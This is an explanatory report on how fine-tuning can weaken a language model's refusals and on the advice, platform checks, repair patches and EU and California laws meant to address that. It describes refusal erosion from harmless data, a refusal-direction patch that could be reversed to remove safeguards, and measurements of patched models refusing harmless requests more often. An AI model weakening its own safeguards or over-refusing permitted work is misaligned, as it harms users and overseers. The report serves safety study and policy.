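OWASP's list of the top risks for language-model applications describes dangers more than actions developers can take. No study seems to have tested whether developers who read it build safer products. Web security has had similar lists for much longer, but *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) points out that well-known weaknesses such as injection flaws are still common after decades of research and documentation. This doesn't prove the lists failed, because such weaknesses might have been even more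 common without them.

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, is voluntary and draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, the tests cover four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts (requests written to make a model misbehave).

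Developers can also run the kit's tests as software, following the steps in AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The developer connects the application, picks a risk, chooses how many prompts to send and gets a grade from A to E, with another model acting as judge. This removes much of the work of turning advice into a test. But the developer still has to find the kit, and an application's good grade for data leaks doesn't show whether it gives false refunds. The pilot and the public consultation helped IMDA make the kit practical but did not measure whether it makes applications safer.

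#### A single place to look

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "resource hub", a free, curated collection of AI security tools and guidance. A short "Start here" section for software developers who aren't security experts would cover common failures, basic checks and safe ways to build things. Each entry would show when it was last reviewed and what it is good for.

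The hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness among the priorities that experts scored. Fourteen people at a workshop rated each idea's importance, and seven others judged how hard it would be to carry out. The final score also accounted for how much work was already under way. The hub was not among the top ten for importance, so it ranked first mostly because it seemed easy to carry out and neglected. The ranking is expert opinion about a proposal and doesn't measure the hub's effect.

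A hub would make good advice easier to find for people who are looking for it. The bicycle shop's programmer has no reason to look for advice on fine-tuning and refusals, so a link inside the fine-tuning software would probably reach more such developers than a separate website would.

Gao and colleagues also suggest that developers keep up with new methods through sites such as Reddit, though they warn that some of the advice there is unreliable. *Sorry for bugging you so much* (2025) cites a study of Reddit posts that found developers rarely discussed privacy until something external prompted them, such as a change in an app store's rules. If they treat AI safety the same way, a developer could read such a forum every day and still miss the finding on harmless data.

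### An experiment on where programmers get advice

The closest evidence that the source of advice changes what people build comes from a study of Android app programming. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 people, most of them students, four programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked. In one, participants had to store a user's login details, either where only the app could read them or where other apps could too.

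One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only two books, and a third only Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. The last group could use anything. The researchers had checked that every source contained secure solutions, and they didn't ask anyone to think about security.

| Source of advice | Tasks with a working solution | Working solutions that were secure | Tasks with a solution that was both |
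|---|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | 40% | 85.7% (18 of 21) | 35% |
| Books | 66% | 73.0% (27 of 37) | 48% |
| Stack Overflow | 67% | 51.4% (18 of 35) | 35% |
| Free choice | 52% | 65.5% (19 of 29) | 34% |

The group using Stack Overflow and the group using the official documentation each produced 18 secure, working solutions. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 solutions that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group produced only 3. The last column, calculated from the other counts, shows that official documentation mainly led to more unfinished tasks.

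Programmers who get stuck at work don't usually give up after half an hour. They may instead do what the free-choice group did, which was to read plenty of official documentation but often copy code from Stack Overflow as time ran out. Accurate guidance is therefore of limited use if people can't get their work done with it. The books did best overall, so advice can be both secure and usable.

The experiment was small, with 13 or 14 people in each group. The 14 participants with recent professional experience finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

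Copied code is also common outside the laboratory. *Sorry for bugging you so much* cites an analysis of 1.3 million Android apps, 15.4% of which contained code from Stack Overflow. Of those, 97.9%, or about 196,000 apps, had at least one insecure snippet. Some of their developers might have written equally insecure code on their own.

Developers who fine-tune a model may copy their training script from a tutorial. If the script ends when training ends, they will skip testing whether the model still refuses harmful requests. If somebody adds that test to a popular script, later users will run it whether or not they know why it is there. Good example code is therefore partly a way to teach developers and partly a built-in safeguard.

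### Do coding assistants pass on safety advice?

Many developers now ask an AI coding assistant instead of searching a website. In principle, the assistant is an ideal way to deliver safety advice because it can see the code and is available while the developer works.

Older assistants often missed the chance to warn developers about insecure code. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 300 Stack Overflow questions about code that contained security weaknesses. In one, a programmer asked why extra characters appeared after each web address in a file. The code also switched off the check that a website is genuine. All three models explained the extra characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

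The models detected between 12.6% and 40% of the weaknesses, depending on the model and the group of questions, so most people who needed a warning wouldn't have received one. When a response did include a warning, it usually explained the cause, the possible attack and the remedy more fully than the human answers on Stack Overflow.

In a trial with 50 of the questions, adding a short phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" helped somewhat. Giving the model the results of a program that scans code for weaknesses also showed promise. Neither helps a developer who doesn't think of security.

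Developers who know about a danger may still not mention it to an AI assistant. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched them do programming tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the engineers included a security requirement in their first prompt, although some had just described the relevant danger in the interview. How long they had worked with AI tools didn't reliably predict how well they did on security.

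Bappy and colleagues conclude that engineers now tend to think about security when they review code rather than when they ask an assistant to write it. Their study was small, and they recruited participants partly through personal contacts. A careful review can still catch problems that the first prompt left open, but deadlines limit the time for review. Some engineers had invented their own precautions, such as saving a standard prompt that mentions security or asking the assistant at the end whether any concerns remained. These worked when people used them, but the software didn't remind anyone to do so.

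Reminding developers about security may help. Bappy and colleagues describe an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which many developers trusted insecure suggestions from a rigged version of ChatGPT. Security prompts and guidelines reduced the use of insecure code. Asking for security also made a large difference in the password experiments.

These results are a poor guide to current assistants. Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, and newer models have also overtaken Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best current models may detect far more, but no published study seems to have tested whether they bring up safety unprompted when someone wants to fine-tune a chat model. Researchers could test this quite cheaply by asking each assistant many times for help with training a model on customer emails and counting how often it recommends a refusal test or adds one to the script.

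### Automatic checks on fine-tuning platforms

Some companies that offer fine-tuning as an online service check each customer's model automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for customers who fine-tune GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4:

1. Before training, Microsoft screens the data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set level of severity, it stops the job and names the category.
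2. After training, Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the new model and looks for harmful answers in the same categories. If there are too many, the customer can't deploy the model.

Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a model that fails. The second check matters more for benign fine-tuning, since harmless data should pass the first.

The four categories don't include fraud or malware, two of the subjects on which Qi and colleagues' fine-tuned models complied most often. The shop's assistant could pass and still help a customer write a convincing scam. The service also records only whether the developer may deploy the model, so a developer whose model passed can't see whether it only just passed, or how much safety it lost in training.

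Microsoft gives no figures there for how many models fail. The closest evidence of an effect is Fraser and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini became less likely to fulfil harmful requests after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. But a pass/fail test can't make a model safer, so if OpenAI's safeguards caused the improvement, they must have included something more than the test.

#### A default that is disappearing

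OpenAI also runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*. Fewer developers will benefit from these checks in future because the company is closing its fine-tuning service. New users can no longer get access, according to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*. Existing users can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, according to a customer notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*. OpenAI also plans to shut down Evals, its tool for writing and running tests, on November 30, 2026, and directs users to Promptfoo instead.

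In February 2026, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for existing customers. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) mentions hundreds of customers who use fine-tuned versions of the two models. Far more people fine-tune open models.

Some of OpenAI's customers will probably switch to open models, which they can train on their own or rented computers. Nobody will test the resulting models unless the developer does or the training software includes a test. A developer who didn't know about OpenAI's check could lose that protection without noticing.

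#### Checks that block harmless work

Automatic checks can also obstruct developers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that OpenAI had rejected a training file as unsafe although its own content filter found nothing wrong with the file. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a developer reported that a model had failed the safety test even though it was trained with the same data and settings as one that had passed. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again.

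Two complaints are too few to show how common such mistakes are, but in both cases the developer failed a test without learning why and couldn't tell whether the model or the test was at fault.

### Fine-tuning without losing the refusals

Researchers have also looked for ways to keep a model's refusals intact during fine-tuning. *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) sorts these methods by when they apply. Before fine-tuning, the upstream developer can harden the model, for instance by simulating later training and teaching the model to resist it. During fine-tuning, the downstream developer can limit how the weights change or add safety examples to the data. Afterwards, someone can find and correct the harmful changes to the weights.

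Adding safety examples is the easiest method to explain, and it would work like this for the bicycle shop:

1. The programmer collects a few hundred harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal.
2. The programmer mixes these with the old customer emails.
3. The software trains the model on the mixture. Each batch of emails pushes the model towards the shop's style of answer, and the refusals push it back towards declining harmful requests.
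4. The programmer tests the result on different harmful requests and on ordinary questions.

In some versions, the developer can also choose how much the safety examples count:

total error = error on the emails + *c* × error on the safety examples

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. If *c* is small, the model may still lose its refusals. A large *c* protects them better but may make the model worse at answering emails or too ready to refuse.

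This reduces the damage but doesn't prevent all of it. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, safety examples cut the rate of harmful answers after training on Alpaca from 40–45% to 17–28%, still well above the rate before that training. The shop would therefore still need the test in step 4.

Developers will struggle to find out which method is best. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 methods from about a year of research and found that more than 60% had been tested on a combination of datasets that no other method used. Their toolkit lets fine-tuning researchers run different methods under the same conditions, which should make later comparisons fairer, but it doesn't give developers a ready-made safeguard.

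### Repairing a model afterwards

The Safety Direction Adapter, which Han and Takahashi published in November 2026, is a patch for models that somebody has already fine-tuned. It needs no further training, and the same patch fits every derivative of one original model. They tried several versions, and their main one works like this:

1. They give the original, safety-trained model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. At each layer, they record the model's internal state just before it would start to reply.
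2. They average the states for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, *v*, that points from "harmless" towards "harmful" inside the model. They scale it to a length of 1.
3. They use *v* to calculate a small change to some of the weights in that layer.
4. They save the changes as a separate file, which a developer can load onto a fine-tuned derivative and remove again later.

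If *W* is one of the tables of weights (a matrix), the change is:

Δ*W* = λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

The part in brackets measures how strongly *W* already pushes the model's state along *v*, and the formula adds a fraction λ of that push. With λ = 0.2, the setting for the smaller models, the push along *v* becomes 20% stronger and everything at right angles to *v* stays the same.

The patch therefore widens the internal gap between harmful and harmless requests, which Cao and colleagues found had shrunk in models with weakened refusals. Finding the directions for the small models took a minute or two on one graphics processor.

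#### Gains and costs

The table gives average scores before and after the patch. All four scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. "Accepts harmless requests" measures how well a model avoids unnecessary refusals.

| Derivatives tested | Safety | Resists helping cyberattacks | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of Llama-3.2-1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
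| 4 of Qwen3-1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
| 4 of Llama-3.1-8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| 4 of Qwen3.5-27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Safety improved in every group, and the small Llama models ended up safer on average than the official version, whose safety score was 55.8. Every group also refused more harmless requests. The largest models lost the most, with drops of 7.6 points in accepting harmless requests and 2.5 points in general ability. Their average over all four scores fell slightly.

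The harmless test requests are ones that models tend to refuse. Even the official Llama-3.2-1B model scored only 27.4 on them, so a shop's customers, who mostly ask about orders, would probably notice less of a difference. The small Llama models' general ability scores are too low to reveal much about side effects.

The balance between resisting harmful requests and accepting harmless ones depends heavily on the method. An alternative version that used one direction for all layers raised the small Qwen models' resistance to helping with cyberattacks by 26.8 points, but it lowered their score for accepting harmless requests to 4.6, which would make them almost useless for such requests.

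Han and Takahashi also compared their patch with two earlier ones on the Llama-3.2-1B derivatives:

| Patch | How it works | Safety | Accepts harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | Adjusts the model's internal state while it answers | +5.8 | −13.8 | −6.2 |
| RESTA | Adds part of the difference between a safe and an unsafe version of the original | +5.9 | +1.6 | −0.5 |
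| Safety Direction Adapter | Strengthens the "harmful" direction in the weights | +8.5 | −2.1 | 0.0 |

RESTA and the new patch both gained an average of 2.3 points across the four scores. A shop that worries about turning customers away might prefer RESTA. SafetyLock's developers had reported that it cut harmful answers from about 60% to under 1%, but they tested it on models they had fine-tuned themselves. Its weaker result here may mean patches do worse on models that other people have made and shared.

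#### A patch can make a model worse

Despite the favorable averages, three of the eight Llama derivatives scored worse overall after the patch. One was Vikhr-Instruct, which was already safer than the official model. The patch raised its safety score by only 0.5 points and lowered its score for accepting harmless requests by 4.8. Aegis-SFT-DPO, which had lost far more safety in fine-tuning, gained 6.5 points overall.

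Patching every derivative without testing it first would therefore be a mistake. When Han and Takahashi used everyday Alpaca instructions as the harmless examples in step 1, the patch improved Vikhr-Instruct slightly overall. They tried this on only two models, so it may not work in general.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. Han and Takahashi used about 60% of the prompts from each test to find the directions and scored the models on the rest, so the patch may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of requests. For the small models, using only one of the three AI judges could turn the average safety gain into a loss. The researchers did not test attackers who adapt their prompts to the patched model.

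The same file could weaken refusals if someone reversed the direction, so Han and Takahashi plan to release the patches in stages, with a review for misuse. This is sensible, but if developers have to apply for a patch, those who don't know they need it won't get it.

### What is switched on by default?

This was roughly the position in early December 2026:

| Safeguard | On by default? |
|---|---|
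| Screening of training data | Yes, for the models that Microsoft lists. OpenAI also rejects some files. |
| Safety test after fine-tuning | Yes, on both companies' services, though OpenAI's is closing. |
| The same test for open models | Not unless the training software or hosting company includes one. |
| Training that preserves refusals | Apparently not. The developer has to choose a method and find safety examples. |
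| Safety Direction Adapter | No. The developer would have to get the patch and load it. |

Customers of large companies, who can't download the weights, have the most automatic protection. Developers who fine-tune open models have the widest choice of methods but the least protection if they do nothing. The bicycle shop's programmer, who started from a model on a hub, is in the second group.

### The dispute over defaults

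The main argument for defaults is that they don't depend on anyone having received a finding, understood it or found time to act on it. Bappy and colleagues cite a study by Ortloff and colleagues, which found that over a decade non-experts took up more of the experts' online security habits, such as two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in). Easier software and requirements from institutions accounted for much of the change.

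A safeguard is much weaker when developers have to choose to use it. In the 2017 password experiment, five students had Spring's secure storage function but were given no security instruction, and none of them used the function. Bappy and colleagues also cite research in which developers avoided code scanners because the warnings were hard to interpret or didn't make clear how serious a problem was.

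#### Defaults can't foresee every product

Microsoft can test any model for violent answers, but it can't know that the shop's assistant must never recommend the wrong brake pads. A fixed threshold may also be wrong for some customers. A charity's model for talking with people about self-harm might fail a general test because of the subject, even if the charity's counsellors would approve of its answers.

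The same applies to integration. A tool's maker could require human approval for payments by default, which would help many shops. Someone at each shop would still have to decide who may approve a refund and what that person needs to see. Those decisions can't be built into a general default, so developers need some knowledge of how such systems fail.

#### Defaults may encourage neglect

Developers might also stop checking things for themselves. Ortloff and colleagues found that as security becomes more automatic and less visible, people lose some of their awareness and sense of control. Sajadi and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more confident in it. The assistant wasn't a safety feature, so the experiment is only indirect evidence. Nobody seems to have measured whether an automatic test after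 fine-tuning makes developers more careless.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 developers have models with weakened refusals, and 120 of them would find the problem by testing. An automatic test that catches the problem in 600 of the models is a clear improvement, even if all 120 developers stop running their own tests.

But suppose the same 120 would also have found faults in their refund tools, which the automatic test doesn't cover. If they now assume that the platform has dealt with safety, nobody finds those faults. Whether defaults do more good than harm depends largely on whether they lead developers to neglect dangers the defaults don't cover. Clear labels might limit this. "We tested for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and for nothing else" is harder to misread than "Safety check passed".

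#### A failed check can teach something

The two strategies also overlap, because a developer is probably most willing to learn about a problem when it has just stopped a launch. In its sample message for a failed model, Microsoft names the harmful categories and asks the customer to "review your training data set". That is good advice if the data contain something harmful, but after benign fine-tuning, the customer could read every example and find nothing wrong.

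A better message would explain that training on harmless data can weaken refusals, give the failure rate before and after training, and suggest adding safety examples or training more gently. The developer would then learn about the finding when it was useful, without reading a paper.

An experiment could compare these options by giving some fine-tuners a one-page explanation, others a program that tests refusals automatically, and others a program that also explains any failure. A comparison group would get none of these. Everyone would also get a refund tool with no spending limit, a fault the refusal tests don't check for. If people with the automatic test missed that fault more often than the comparison group did, it would be good evidence that built-in safety checks encourage developers to neglect other problems.

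## What does the law require model makers and modifiers to do?

Since August 2025, EU law has required the makers of many AI models to give information about those models to the companies that build on them. But the required information doesn't include safety test results, and the makers of many open models are exempt. People who fine-tune a model rarely take on duties of their own under these rules, even if they have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

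### What makers have to pass on

The EU's 2024 AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Training a model with about a billion weights typically takes that much, so most popular chat models probably qualify.

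The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers AI systems that other companies build on these models. Suppose the bicycle shop has customers in the EU and so has to follow the Act.

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, an online copy of the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, makers must write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into an AI system, keep it up to date and make it available. The documentation has to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own legal duties. It must also contain at least the eleven items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*:

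| What the maker must describe | Does it concern safety? |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Slightly, if it shows which uses to avoid |
| Acceptable use policies | Yes |
| Release date and methods of distribution | No |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware or software | Possibly, for an assistant with tools |
| Versions of related software | No |
| Architecture and number of parameters | No |
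| Type and format of inputs and outputs | No |
| Licence | No |
| Technical means of integration, such as instructions for use | Possibly |
| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No |
| Type, source and selection of the data for training and testing | Indirectly |

The acceptable use policies are the only item on the list directly about preventing harm. The list doesn't cover refusal rates, known failures or the effects of fine-tuning. A short model card like Qwen's already contains a good part of what the list covers.

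Makers must keep a second document for regulators that includes the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. They give it to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) or a national authority on request. A maker could still leave those results out of the version for the shop.

The shop might argue that it can't have a good understanding of a model's limitations without knowing how easily fine-tuning weakens its refusals. The maker could reply that it had supplied every item in the annex and that the Act lets it protect trade secrets. The shop's reading of "limitations" seems reasonable, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the word authoritatively.

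#### The exemption for open models

The shop probably can't make that argument, because it took its model from a hub. Makers don't have to write either document if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, whose failure or misuse could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

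Most Qwen models have a standard open-source licence, so the smaller ones are probably exempt. Models whose licences restrict use, as Meta's does for Llama, may not qualify for the exemption. A company that adds restrictions for safety may therefore have more paperwork than one that adds none.

The European Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that openness already provides transparency. Open weights let the shop run its own safety tests, but somebody has to know that a test is necessary, and the weights contain no warning. Exempt makers still have to publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, so these rules may help copyright owners more than fine-tuners.

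### The Code of Practice

Makers can show that they comply with the Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments. Its transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July, comes with a standard documentation form. The maker fills in one form for both regulators and downstream companies, and each entry is marked with its intended readers.

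The chapter covers Annex XII and the first part of Annex XI, the corresponding list for regulators. It does not cover the second part of Annex XI, which asks makers of models with systemic risk for evaluation results and details of adversarial testing. The form should make models easier to compare, but it therefore adds little safety information for downstream developers. The chapter says that makers may need to take new technical developments into account to keep the information useful. A maker could reasonably treat the research on fine-tuning as one of these developments.

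The European Commission expects makers to offer the documentation proactively. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had makers publish contact details so that downstream companies could request it, and the final version kept this arrangement. A company with lawyers will probably know to ask, but the shop's programmer may never learn that the documentation is available.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

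### When does a modifier become a provider?

The Act calls the company responsible for a model its "provider". Someone who modifies the model can become the provider of a new one, with duties of their own. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens.

According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a modifier becomes a provider by significantly changing the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used in the original training. A modifier who doesn't know that amount and can't estimate it should use a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has systemic risk.

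#### A small fine-tune, measured against the threshold

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 8 billion weights on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, which was enough to weaken Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Assume that each example is 500 tokens long and that the training goes through the data three times, for a total of 2.4 million tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the computing involved:

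FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², so the developer could repeat the run about 290,000 times before reaching the threshold. To reach it in a single pass, they would need about 1.4 billion examples of that length. The real threshold for such a model is probably higher. PPC Land reports that the Commission's guidelines list eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion weights, which took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. A model with 8 billion weights would usually take more.

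Lowering the threshold would not fix this. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing harmful requests after training on 1,600 maths problems, so no compute limit could reliably separate that fine-tune from the one that weakened the model. A compute threshold is a more sensible way to identify developers who have made a model much more capable, and developers can estimate their compute before they start. The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that most developers could build on existing models without taking on the duties of a model's maker.

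Even crossing the threshold would change little for refusals, because the Commission limits a modifier's documentation to the changes made and the new training data. For an ordinary model, that would not include a comparison of refusals before and after the modification.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, notes that the Commission wants a case-by-case assessment of what counts as a significant change. A regulator could therefore take an interest in a smaller modification. But the Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, and the shop can safely assume that a modification using its emails won't.

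### What is in force in December 2026?

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment did not change the documentation duty or Annex XII. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that it did not delay the existing duties for general-purpose models.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
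| Makers must inform companies that build on their models | In force since August 2, 2025. Makers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027. |
| The Commission can fine makers | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | Delayed until December 2, 2027 |
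| High-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules | Delayed until August 2, 2028 |

So far, the AI Office has enforced the rules mostly through technical discussions with companies, and it expects to use its formal powers when those aren't enough, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Detailed rules on how the Commission evaluates models and imposes fines took effect on August 10, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* records.

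#### A weaker duty to learn

Article 4 of the Act comes closest to requiring that downstream developers know something about safety. It originally required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI systems had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July, they have only had to "take measures to support" it and don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers decided that the stricter version didn't suit every company and was a burden on smaller ones.

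That concern is fair, because a ten-person company can't easily prove what its programmer understands. The amended article also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply. An example about retesting a model after fine-tuning would reach companies that never read safety research, though the article doesn't require such an example.

#### A duty to disclose failures, from late 2027

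The same amendments added a requirement much closer to what a fine-tuner needs. Anyone who turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one takes over as its provider. The original provider must then give them technical documentation, access for testing where relevant, and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

This duty belongs to the delayed high-risk rules, so it will not apply before December 2027. It covers changes to a complete AI system, not the download of a bare model, and the original provider can avoid it by clearly specifying that nobody should turn the system into a high-risk one. A shop's refund assistant is unlikely to be high-risk. Still, the wording shows that a law can explicitly require a supplier to share information about failures without requiring it to foresee every product.

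For high-risk systems, the Act also requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its suppliers, setting out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The agreement requirement may be difficult to apply to open models, since Alibaba, for example, seems unlikely to sign an agreement with everyone who downloads Qwen for a hiring tool.

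### California's frontier AI law

California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in 2025. Chae and colleagues point out that it applies mainly to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Large developers of such models must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their assessment of those risks.

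Downstream developers can read these disclosures, which are addressed to the public and contain more about safety than Annex XII requires. But the disclosures concern dangers such as help with biological weapons, and the law does not require companies to report a model's refusal rate after ordinary fine-tuning. The law also excludes nearly all the models that a small company could fine-tune on its own or rented computers. The EU rightly directs its documentation to downstream developers but requires little safety information in it. California requires more, but only for a handful of models, and developers must work out what the information means for their products.

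### Options for regulating modification

Williams and colleagues weigh three approaches, which governments could also combine.

#### Rules for downstream developers

A regulator could require people who modify models to register, test the result, restore lost safeguards or report incidents. It could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original maker, and well-meaning developers would know what the law expected of them. The duties could also build on the maker's work. For example, a modifier could add a page to the maker's documentation, or show that its changes stayed within limits the maker had tested.

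The burden would fall hardest on small firms. A start-up might give up on a useful product, or ignore the rules because it lacked the staff to comply and didn't expect anyone to check. Regulators would have thousands of developers to supervise. Modifiers also can't show that they stayed within tested limits if the model's maker never published any. A developer who fine-tunes through an API may be unable to fix the problems they find in the model.

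Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a narrower rule. It would cover a modified model only if the law already regulates the original and the developer either significantly altered the safeguards "intentionally or knowingly" or had other reasons to believe the risk might be unacceptable. These developers would have to register and show either that they had not raised the risk too far or that they had dealt with it.

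This rule would spare most small firms, but it would also miss the typical case of benign fine-tuning, in which a developer weakens a model's refusals without knowing that harmless data can do so. It might also discourage testing, because a bad result would give the developer the knowledge that triggers the duties. A clear warning from the maker would help, since Williams and colleagues count such a warning among the reasons a developer might have to suspect an unacceptable risk.

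#### Rules for upstream developers

Lawmakers could instead require makers to study how others are likely to modify their models and to limit the resulting risks. Makers are far fewer than modifiers and have more money and expertise. One company could fine-tune its model on a few ordinary datasets and publish the results for thousands of developers. Researchers already run such experiments, so a large company should easily be able to do so. The maker of a closed model could also vet customers, limit how much they fine-tune or monitor the modified versions.

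Most of those controls stop working once somebody has downloaded the weights. A licence can forbid dangerous modifications, but makers of open models have few ways to discover violations. Chae and colleagues add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link. Makers of closed models might overreact by banning useful modifications or storing customers' conversations to prove compliance. Neither kind of maker can predict every modification.

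These are good objections to restricting or monitoring developers. They are much weaker against a duty to test a few common kinds of fine-tuning and publish the results. Such a duty would work for both open and closed models and would not restrict developers. In the EU, however, it would miss many open models unless lawmakers also narrowed the exemption.

#### Guidance and liability

Governments could also avoid new rules on modification, and either publish voluntary guidance or clarify who is liable for harm.

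Guidance is quick to issue and lets a government try out a requirement before making it compulsory. Williams and colleagues suggest guidance under which makers would recommend tests for modified models and notify developers whose changes appear to have increased the risk. Developers could cite it when they ask a supplier for information. The main objection is that many developers have limited resources and no obligation to follow it. Part of the suggested guidance also relies on developers suspecting a problem first, because they would assess a modified model if they thought they might have made it riskier.

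Liability would work through tort law, which lets people claim compensation from somebody who harmed them by failing to take reasonable care. It can cover dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about, and developers owe nothing under it if their products do no harm. But an injured customer would have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm, which is difficult without access to the model. The contract between a maker and a developer may also determine which of them bears the cost.

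Guidance and liability could strengthen each other. If a government recommended repeating safety tests after fine-tuning, a court might consider that recommendation when deciding whether a developer had been careful enough. The shop's owner would then have a financial reason to ask whether anyone had run the tests.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and making sure that any rules for upstream developers cover the risks of modification. If modified models still caused enough harm, they would add duties for some downstream developers. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, possibly because incidents are hard to trace to a modification and news reports rarely mention whether anyone had modified the model. A government that wants to wait for better evidence would first need incident reports that record which model the product used and whether anyone had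 fine-tuned it.
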